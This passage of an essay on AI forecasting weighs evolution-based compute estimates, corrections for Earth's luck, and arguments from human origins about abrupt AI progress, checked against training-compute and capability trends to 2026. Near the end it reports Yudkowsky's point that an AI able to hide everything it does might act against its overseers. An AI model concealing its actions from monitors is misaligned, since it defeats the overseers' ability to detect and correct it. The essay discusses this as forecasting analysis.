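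where $c$ is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. They put the result between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$. The top of the range matches their most detailed neuron models, for which $c$ is about $10^{10}$. The bottom seems to be a slip, because the cheapest models they list cost about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, and that gives $10^{34}$. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the total is $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP as published, or upwards of $3 \times 10^{41}$ with the low end corrected.

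Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines reached a similar figure by way of worms. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

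This total is the *evolution anchor*. Assuming 302 neurons per nematode, Cotra's estimate works out to about 30 FLOP per second per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's $10^{25}$ neurons would raise her total to about $3 \times 10^{42}$ FLOP, so insects add more computation than she allowed for, though not much more on this scale.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution would still require too much computation after another century of steady hardware progress. The argument from evolutionary algorithms would therefore work only if engineers could search far more efficiently than nature, which Shulman and Bostrom thought plausible. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, does much of its selection in contests between parasites and immune systems, and often selects against intelligence because big brains use energy and mature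 slowly. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they saw no good way to tell which.

Cotra used her figure as one of six guesses at the computation needed to train an AI system that would transform the world, and gave it 10% of the weight. The guess assumes that human designers and their algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. Many readers, including Sempere, were more interested in the figure as an upper limit on the computation needed.

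Ege Erdil checked the ceiling against Earth's energy supply. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of the anchor's critics, describes his calculation. The Sun supplies Earth with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year. Erdil divided this by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. He then cut the result by about eleven orders of magnitude, because real systems are far less efficient and little of the energy goes to evolution. Over a billion years this comes to $10^{45}$ FLOP.

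Ahuja and Schmidt instead converted energy into computation at the efficiency of a human body, and proposed a lower ceiling of $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, which looks too low. A human brain running at Cotra's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second on about 20 watts performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. If tissue that efficient used a thousandth of Earth's energy, it would perform $2 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP in a billion years. The true share is probably much smaller, but a ceiling shouldn't depend on a guess about it.

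### The planets that failed

In 2022 Erdil pointed out that these totals cover only one planet. If evolution ran on many planets and produced general intelligence on few of them, people would still find themselves on one of the few. To turn Earth's total into a real ceiling, we would have to divide it by the probability that this much computation is enough. Under Hard Intelligence, that means multiplying $10^{41}$ by $10^{1000}$. People who accept SIA can dismiss such a case, but Erdil doesn't accept it, and he saw no other way to put a useful limit on the correction.

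Good and bad luck don't cancel in these estimates, because planets where evolution was unlucky mostly have nobody on them to make estimates. Correcting for luck therefore requires shifting the estimate as well as widening its error bars.

The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, the co-author of the 2012 paper) suggested that Erdil's multiplication corrected too much. Running a search on many planets and keeping the best result uses computation less efficiently than running one search for longer. Suppose intelligence needs two hard steps, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during a planet's habitable window. With separate planets, both steps must happen on the same one, which takes over a million tries. A single search that runs a few thousand times longer will probably complete one step, keep it, and then complete the other.

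Erdil at first replied that this didn't help. In an infinite universe the number of failed planets has no upper limit, so even a correction that grew extremely slowly with that number could be as large as you like. But he then noticed that Hanson's hard-steps model says how much a longer search is worth. The chance of completing $N$ hard steps grows as the $N$th power of the time available. If it is $10^{-20}$ in one habitable window, and a search runs $k$ times longer, success becomes likely when

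$$10^{-20} \times k^N \approx 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \approx 10^{20/N}.$$

| Hard steps ($N$) | How much longer the search must run | Orders of magnitude | Cotra's total after correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ times | 20 | $10^{61}$ |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ times | 10 | $10^{51}$ |
| 3 | 5 million times | 6.7 | $5 \times 10^{47}$ |
| 4 | 100,000 times | 5 | $10^{46}$ |
| 6 | 2,200 times | 3.3 | $2 \times 10^{44}$ |
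| 10 | 100 times | 2 | $10^{43}$ |

The power law stops being exact as success becomes likely, but the error is small. If the steps are equally hard, the full calculation for even odds gives a factor of about 170,000 for four steps and 210 for ten.

More hard steps make the correction smaller, because the table fixes the steps' combined probability at $10^{-20}$, and having more of them makes each one easier. Erdil took Hanson's estimate to be about ten steps, which makes the correction a factor of 100, small next to the other uncertainties.

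### Where the correction breaks down

The formula relies on the steps being about equally hard. Say there are four steps, three with an expected wait of 100 habitable windows each and one with an expected wait of 4 trillion. The chance of completing them all in one window is still about $10^{-20}$. A search that runs a few hundred times longer will finish the three easier steps, but beyond that, more time helps only with the hard one. To have even odds of completing all four, the search must run about 3 trillion times longer, which is 12.5 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

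The hardest step generally sets the length of the search, so $20/N$ is close to the smallest possible correction. The most serious weakness in the reply is that we can't infer from the dates of past steps how much they differed in difficulty.

The figure of $10^{-20}$ is also uncertain. It comes from Hanson's account of why the sky looks empty and why humans arrived so early, which implies roughly one expanding civilisation for every $10^{20}$ planets. If many civilisations arise but never expand, intelligence is more common and the correction shrinks. If Hanson's account is wrong, intelligence could be much rarer. If the chance were $10^{-1000}$ and there were four equal steps, the correction would be 250 orders of magnitude. The reply therefore makes Erdil's problem manageable only for people who already have reason to think that the chance isn't astronomically small.

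More time doesn't help with a try-once step or a permanent dead end. If only one early nervous system in $10^{10}$ can evolve into a human-level brain, and the others can never do so later, a programmer has to start about $10^{10}$ separate runs. Programmers, unlike planets, can copy the result of a hard step from one run into all the others, which makes parallel searching nearly as good as one long search. But they would have to recognise the step when it happened, and the important change might be an obscure feature with no visible benefit for millions of years.

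Finally, much of Earth's luck may have nothing to do with brains. The evolution anchor starts with the first neurons, so it leaves out the computation needed to evolve life and complex cells, neither of which AI designers need. If every hard step came before neurons, the correction disappears, however lucky Earth was. But a single hard step after that point restores most of it. With four equally hard steps and a total chance of $10^{-20}$, each has an expected wait of about 45,000 habitable windows. A simulation that began with the first neurons, with only the last step left, would still need to run for about 170,000 times the billion years that the anchor covers. Skipping the other three steps shortens the whole search only about fivefold.

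Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction between 0 and 6 orders of magnitude, which places the anchor between $10^{41}$ and $10^{47}$ FLOP. They cite a range of 3 to 12 hard steps from Hanson's model, and the formula gives 6.7 orders for three steps and 1.7 for twelve. They allow for no correction because of Erdil's argument that human intelligence arose too quickly for a hard step. As they present it, every relevant ability appeared in the last 10 million years, roughly since our ancestors split from those of gorillas. But the wait for the step may have begun long before that, so this is a weak reason to drop the correction. Six orders is reasonable if we accept Hanson's model and assume equal steps, but the correction could be larger.

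### The cost of a world

Sempere raised a separate problem, which would remain even if every planet with worms eventually produced people. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation of evolution has to include the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board, a simulation of evolving worms has to include soil, food and other worms. Sempere didn't know how detailed this world would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, at about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, to a planet simulated in as much detail as weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere.

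Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation it would take to run such programs for a billion years. Minecraft would need $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP and an older atmospheric simulation $4 \times 10^{29}$, both negligible beside $10^{41}$. But one copy of Minecraft can't provide surroundings for $10^{21}$ worms. Doubling Cotra's estimate, so that the world gets as much computation as the brains, would leave only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings. Giving each worm a fifth of the computation Minecraft needs would bring the total to $10^{48}$ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a blogger's estimate of $10^{60}$ FLOP for a simulation at the level of atoms, which assumes an implausibly low 1 FLOP per second for each atom.

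Nobody knows which of these worlds is enough. Ahuja and Schmidt had planned to find out, but gave up after about twenty hours because they saw no reliable way to identify the simplest world in which intelligence would evolve. Shulman and Bostrom had argued that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature and use less computation. That seems likely, but a ceiling based on a designed environment would depend on a guess that intelligence would evolve there, instead of on the fact that it evolved in nature.

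Developers of language models have largely avoided this computation. Most of their systems' early training consists of predicting text that people have already written, which takes almost no computation to supply.

### Training runs in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took under $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training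 in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The largest models may have used more. Nesov (2026), in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimated $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the largest of 2026. After Anthropic's disclosure, however, he used a figure of about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| A human brain over 30 years, at Cotra's $10^{15}$ FLOP per second | $10^{24}$ |
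| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under $10^{26}$ |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Nesov's forecast for the largest model of 2031 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ |
| Evolution anchor with 6 orders added for luck | $10^{47}$ |

Measured in factors of ten, the computation used in the training runs of 2026 is far closer to that of one human lifetime than to that of evolution. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the computation estimated for a lifetime, and about one 200-trillionth of the computation estimated for evolution.

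Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's figures. At that pace it would reach $10^{41}$ FLOP in about 20 years, but the pace can't continue that long without enormous gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the data centre campuses companies were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of around $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At full capacity, the data centre would take about 4.5 trillion years to perform $10^{41}$ FLOP and would use as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun in 39,000 years.

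Literally rerunning evolution is therefore impractical with or without the correction for luck. Evolving intelligence on a computer would require a much more efficient search, and the possible reductions in computation that Shulman and Bostrom mention differ by 20 orders of magnitude. A correction of 6 orders is small compared with that uncertainty, but a correction of 250 orders would far exceed it, and nothing in the history of computing rules out one that large.

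Both figures matter much less to people who expect human-level AI to come from methods like today's. With about $10^{26}$ FLOP, developers have built systems that prove research-level theorems and finish software projects on their own. For those abilities, the ceiling was about 15 orders of magnitude too high. This doesn't show that human intelligence was easy to evolve, because the developers chose the designs and trained the systems on human writing, so they started with much of what evolution had already produced.

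Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing, had objected to the evolution anchor on similar grounds in the 2022 discussion. He argued that a good theory of AI progress should fit past progress, and that a theory based on evolution's total computation gives no reason to expect deep learning to succeed when it did. He preferred the simpler theory that AI gains an ability when researchers can afford about as much computation as it would take to train the smallest part of a brain that does the same job. He thought the anchor's failure seriously undermined Cotra's whole report.

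Erdil answered that the anchor was an upper bound and had never been the report's central estimate. Researchers had scaled up training by six or seven orders of magnitude in the previous decade, and he didn't think the results were strong evidence against a requirement of around $10^{40}$ FLOP for general intelligence.

His answer works for the ceiling, since a ceiling isn't meant to predict when things will happen below it. It works less well for the 10% chance Cotra gave to training actually requiring $10^{41}$. The results since 2022 count heavily against that possibility, though someone who thinks today's systems still lack an essential part of human intelligence could keep a little of the 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt had already judged Cotra's report less informative than it had been two years earlier, because forecasters could by then extrapolate from the progress of real AI systems.

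## Whether one case supports a forecast of sudden AI progress

The case for a sudden jump in AI depends on what kind of change turned apes into humans, and on whether AI developers are likely to come across something similar. It doesn't depend on how probable human intelligence was, because an abrupt change might be a fluke or might happen on every planet with apes. The amount of computation evolution used also has little bearing on whether AI will advance abruptly.

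### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and defended it in a running commentary on an essay by Paul Christiano, which opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Within a few million years, human ancestors moved far ahead of the other apes in a very wide range of abilities.
2. Natural selection could make only a limited number of changes to an ape's brain in that time.
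3. So a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can produce a very large and broad gain in ability.
4. This is a fact about minds in general, and not only about the path evolution happened to take.
5. AI developers will come across a change of this kind, and won't already have got most of its benefits in some other way.
6. So AI will at some point gain a great deal of ability in a short time.

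Premise 2 is fairly secure. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, and evolution must build complicated organs one step at a time. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, A must become common before selection favours B. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ. Yet humans have designed nuclear power stations with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another.

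Selection effects can mislead us about premise 1. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks wider because the species in between died out, and the change looks recent because anyone who studies it lives soon after it. But neither effect changes the six million years since the two lineages split.

The single-case problem arises with premise 4. One lineage can show that a small change sometimes brings a large gain, but not that minds commonly improve this way. Premise 5 is about engineers, so human origins provide no evidence for it.

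Yudkowsky suggests one way to check premise 3. If each improvement in brains had been much harder to evolve than the last, the leading species should have slowed down while others caught up, and several species should now be close to our level. Poison shows this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest. But humans may have displaced their nearest rivals, which weakens the check. It also assumes that other apes were under pressure to catch up, which Christiano denies.

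### Did evolution start late?

In *Takeoff Speeds*, the 2018 essay that Yudkowsky was answering, Christiano argued that selection favoured traits that helped chimpanzees live as chimpanzees, not the ability to invent technology, do science or build up a culture. An individual who passes on knowledge also gains much less from it than the group does. Apes might therefore have gone a long time without a few simple changes that would have made them far better at these things. When circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, they improved quickly.

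Unlike evolution, AI developers try to make systems useful at every stage. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they should adopt it early, while their systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise without a large jump. Christiano still expects growth far faster than any so far, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

His account explains why animals could be clever for so long without a growing culture, and why progress was fast once it began. Confirming it would require knowing when selection for culture started, which fossils don't show. In the comments under his reply to Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes an experiment that would help but would take too long to run. Researchers would breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation and see whether they advance more evenly than our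 ancestors did.

Christiano also put a limit on how much the human case can show. Let $s$ be the probability of his account if minds in fact improve smoothly. If his account predicts the human leap as well as a threshold does, then the leap favours thresholds over smooth improvement by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{s}.$$

The human case can at most double the odds of a threshold if $s$ is 1/2, but it could multiply them by up to 20 if $s$ is 1/20. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away an awkward fact rarely deserve a high prior probability.

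That rule is sensible, but it applies less strongly here because Yudkowsky himself had argued for part of Christiano's account. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he wrote that selection on hominin brains had almost certainly become stronger, perhaps much stronger. The gap between humans and chimpanzees could then have come from much more selection with ordinary returns, and he said we could not firmly conclude that improvements had become easier to find. It is hard to accept these points and still make $s$ very small.

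Yudkowsky's other reply is better. Even if evolution neglected culture, we can't infer from this how smoothly AI will improve, because a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not perform 95% as well as one with all 20. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to known techniques but still departed from the previous trend in computer Go.

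Christiano expected progress in computer Go to look smooth after adjusting for spending, since the field had gone from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He thought spending could not jump like that in an industry that had already spent trillions. He offered this as a prediction and had not checked the figures. His account removes much of the support for premise 4, but it does not establish that AI progress will be smooth.

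### What developers might overlook

Ngo's reply, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asks why no other animal has anything close to human culture. He considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- **Culture isn't much use without other skills (40%).** An ape that copies badly gains little from having teachers.
- **Selection didn't favour it (45%).** This is Christiano's account.
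- **It was too complex (15%).** Learning a language, for instance, may require abilities that chimpanzees lack.

Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest how culture could become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes along a chain with an average length of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The chain of copying has 10 links on average at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. As copying steadily improves, the time that knowledge lasts therefore grows faster and faster. On this explanation, earlier selection for culture would have achieved little, and the leap comes from how culture works. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that must complete a long series of steps without a mistake.

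Ngo has some doubts about Christiano's account, because chimpanzees make sacrifices to help one another, so it must have been possible to overcome the difficulty of rewarding a generous teacher, and because language may have begun among relatives. Still, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. The human record can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how much a little more culture would have benefited an ape.

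He then asks whether developers would do better than evolution. After Minsky and Papert criticised early neural networks in *Perceptrons*, AI researchers neglected the approach for years. Modern developers also leave most of the design to a training algorithm, which can improve only what they measure. Like evolution, they may get their systems' most important abilities as a by-product of training for something else. And if new ideas help more on bigger computers, an idea that everyone overlooks for a decade will produce a larger jump when somebody tries it.

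Ngo gave only a 30% probability that people would continually pursue every simple and powerful change. A commenter on his post objected that even a clumsy optimiser should make fairly continuous progress if it judged every system by how useful it was. The objection is a better answer to the worry about careless developers than to the worry about an idea that nobody has had. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition.

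### Knowledge that outlives its owner

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die because they pass on little besides their genes. Humans also pass on what they learn by teaching their children.

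Pope estimates the size of the effect. If a brain updates itself twice a second, then in a generation of 20 years it makes

$$2 \times 20 \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \approx 1.2 \times 10^9$$

updates, whereas evolution makes one. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still moves about 100,000 times as fast as genes. No comparable reserve is waiting in AI, he says, because developers don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the results and then adjust the design slightly. They put most of their computation into one large training run and keep what it produces.

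His account explains how human abilities could grow enormously over the last 100,000 years while brains hardly changed. The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, since it rests on a guess about how much culture preserves and on the assumption that one update in a brain equals one generation of selection. The account also doesn't explain why humans can accumulate culture when chimpanzees barely can, and the change that made this possible may itself have been a threshold. General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of them caused the growth in abilities. Culture alone also doesn't explain why farming and industry each brought a further acceleration, although better ways of storing and sharing knowledge might.

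AI could also have a bottleneck in passing on what it learns. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so much of what it works out in use is lost unless someone saves it and trains a later model on it. Pope thinks reusing earlier training would bring a modest gain rather than a leap, because each new model uses many times more computation than the last. This is a good argument about training, but a weaker one about what millions of running copies might learn.

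Pope allows that a fast transition could come from AI systems that do AI research, or from systems that seek out their own training data, though he expects either to be less abrupt than the human case. His main conclusion is that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI, then evolution should play no part in the forecast. The logic is sound, but a single case can't establish that we have the right cause. Someone who is 70% sure of Pope's account should still give the analogy a little weight, but only a little.

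### Several causes for one leap

Suppose a forecaster starts with the priors below. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that only one explanation is true, although several could be partly true. Each likelihood is the probability of a leap like the human one if that explanation is true.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a jump in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
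| A threshold in how minds work | 20% | 0.6 | 33% | 60% |
| Late selection for culture | 20% | 0.5 | 28% | 15% |
| Culture preserved what brains learned | 20% | 0.6 | 33% | 15% |
| Steady selection, steady improvement | 40% | 0.05 | 6% | 10% |

The human case is useful because it nearly rules out the last explanation. But it barely distinguishes between the other three, and it raises the overall chance of a jump in AI only from 22% to 30%. For a forecaster who considered only the threshold and steady improvement, with the same relative odds, it would have raised the probability of the threshold from 33% to 86%. Much of the confidence that people draw from human origins may come from leaving out the other explanations.

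### Other leaps in evolution and history

More cases would help distinguish between the explanations. Ngo mentions multicellular life as another possible leap, along with the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago. Multicellular life is more informative because it evolved more than 40 times. Most of those lineages stayed small and simple, and only a handful produced large, complex organisms. The same kind of step can lead to very different results, so inferring the usual result from the lineage that led to us would be risky.

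In a 2008 post that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes, Robin Hanson extended the series into human history, counting perhaps four occasions when growth switched to a much faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he inferred that another switch would be well overdue within a century, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to month.

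Hanson's four cases are better evidence than one would be, but they are stages of a single history, and each depended on the one before. He also chose them because growth sped up. Yudkowsky complains that people who forecast from past cases each choose a different set, and it would be easy to choose a set in which nothing sudden happens.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) provides a larger sample, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It defines a *discontinuity* as progress far above what the earlier trend would have predicted, and measures it by how many years ahead of that trend the progress is. For example, if a quantity at 600 had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

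The researchers called a discontinuity large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear break from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that were both. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. Nuclear weapons, for example, advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A technology can jump on one measure and not on another. Similarly, humans' effect on the planet jumped even though evolution had not selected for it.

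Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of ten years or more ahead of the earlier trend. Chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of trend, though the trend before it covered only two years.

People would be here to study these trends whether or not the trends contained jumps, so observer selection is not a problem. But the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. If a third of those proved large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even that may be too high.

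These figures are hard to turn into a forecast for AI because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, but such jumps made up 1.4% of all new data points. AI systems set new records every few months. For a series with twelve new records in 21 months, the yearly rate implies a 0.2% chance of a large jump, while the rate per data point implies 16%.

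Ngo adds that AI differs from most of these technologies because it depends directly on computing power, which has become exponentially cheaper. He would prefer to compare it with fields with a similar dependence, such as those that use DNA sequencing.

### What AI's own record shows

Direct measurements of AI do not depend on the analogy with human evolution. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024.

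The last column below comes from a straight line fitted to the thirteen record scores that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026.

| Model | Date | Score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150 | 152 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |

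All thirteen records were within about two points of the line. The best score has since risen above the line. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch AI's figures, lists it as 174, which the line would not reach until about April 2027. According to the site, the record has also passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4, which would be surprising if one company had found a secret that the others lacked.

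Part of the departure may come from measurement. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, and scores shift as Epoch AI updates the index. GPT-4's score is 126 in the data behind the table but 122 on Globaia's site.

The departure is tiny by the technology survey's standards. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 140 points, nearly three times the total rise since GPT-4. Measuring discontinuities in years can miss important changes in a field that moves this fast.

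It can also miss a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in the length of task that AI systems can complete. Neither measure jumped, but a doubled pace makes a large difference within a few years.

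So far AI progress looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano expected coding assistants to get a little better with each version and to speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened, and they have improved about as he expected. Yudkowsky could answer that AI has not yet reached the relevant change. He said he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build a machine equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. No one has built anything like *Homo erectus*, so this forecast remains untested.

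Forecasts for the next year or two should rest almost entirely on the measured trend, and human origins should hardly change them. The trend is less reliable further ahead, because smooth progress up to one level is little evidence about whether a threshold lies above it. Suppose there is a one-third chance that a threshold exists somewhere between 130 and 230 on the index, with every point equally likely. If AI climbs from 130 to 174 without reaching it, the chance that it exists falls to 22%. But the remaining probability is spread over a shorter range, so the chance of reaching the threshold in the next 14 points is 5.5%, slightly higher than the 4.7% chance for the first 14. A wider range would make this rise smaller, and nobody knows the true range.

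A trend can also end because its causes change. Yudkowsky's example is computer speed, which for decades doubled about every 18 months while human engineers worked at a constant pace. If the engineers ran on the computers they were designing, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the whole infinite series would finish in

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}.$$

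Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure, since physical limits would prevent it, but the 18-month rule clearly depends on who does the work. Similarly, an index trend measured while people did most AI research may not hold once AI does it. Smooth progress in ability can also have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act.

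His favourite comparison is the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron released $k$ others on average. Below $k = 1$, a single neutron leads to an average total of $1/(1-k)$ neutrons, which is 100 when $k$ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Yet Enrico Fermi's team, who built the reactor in 1942, could predict which layer of uranium and graphite would start the chain reaction. They measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and they knew from theory what to plot. AI researchers have no theory of that kind, although they have plenty of measurements.
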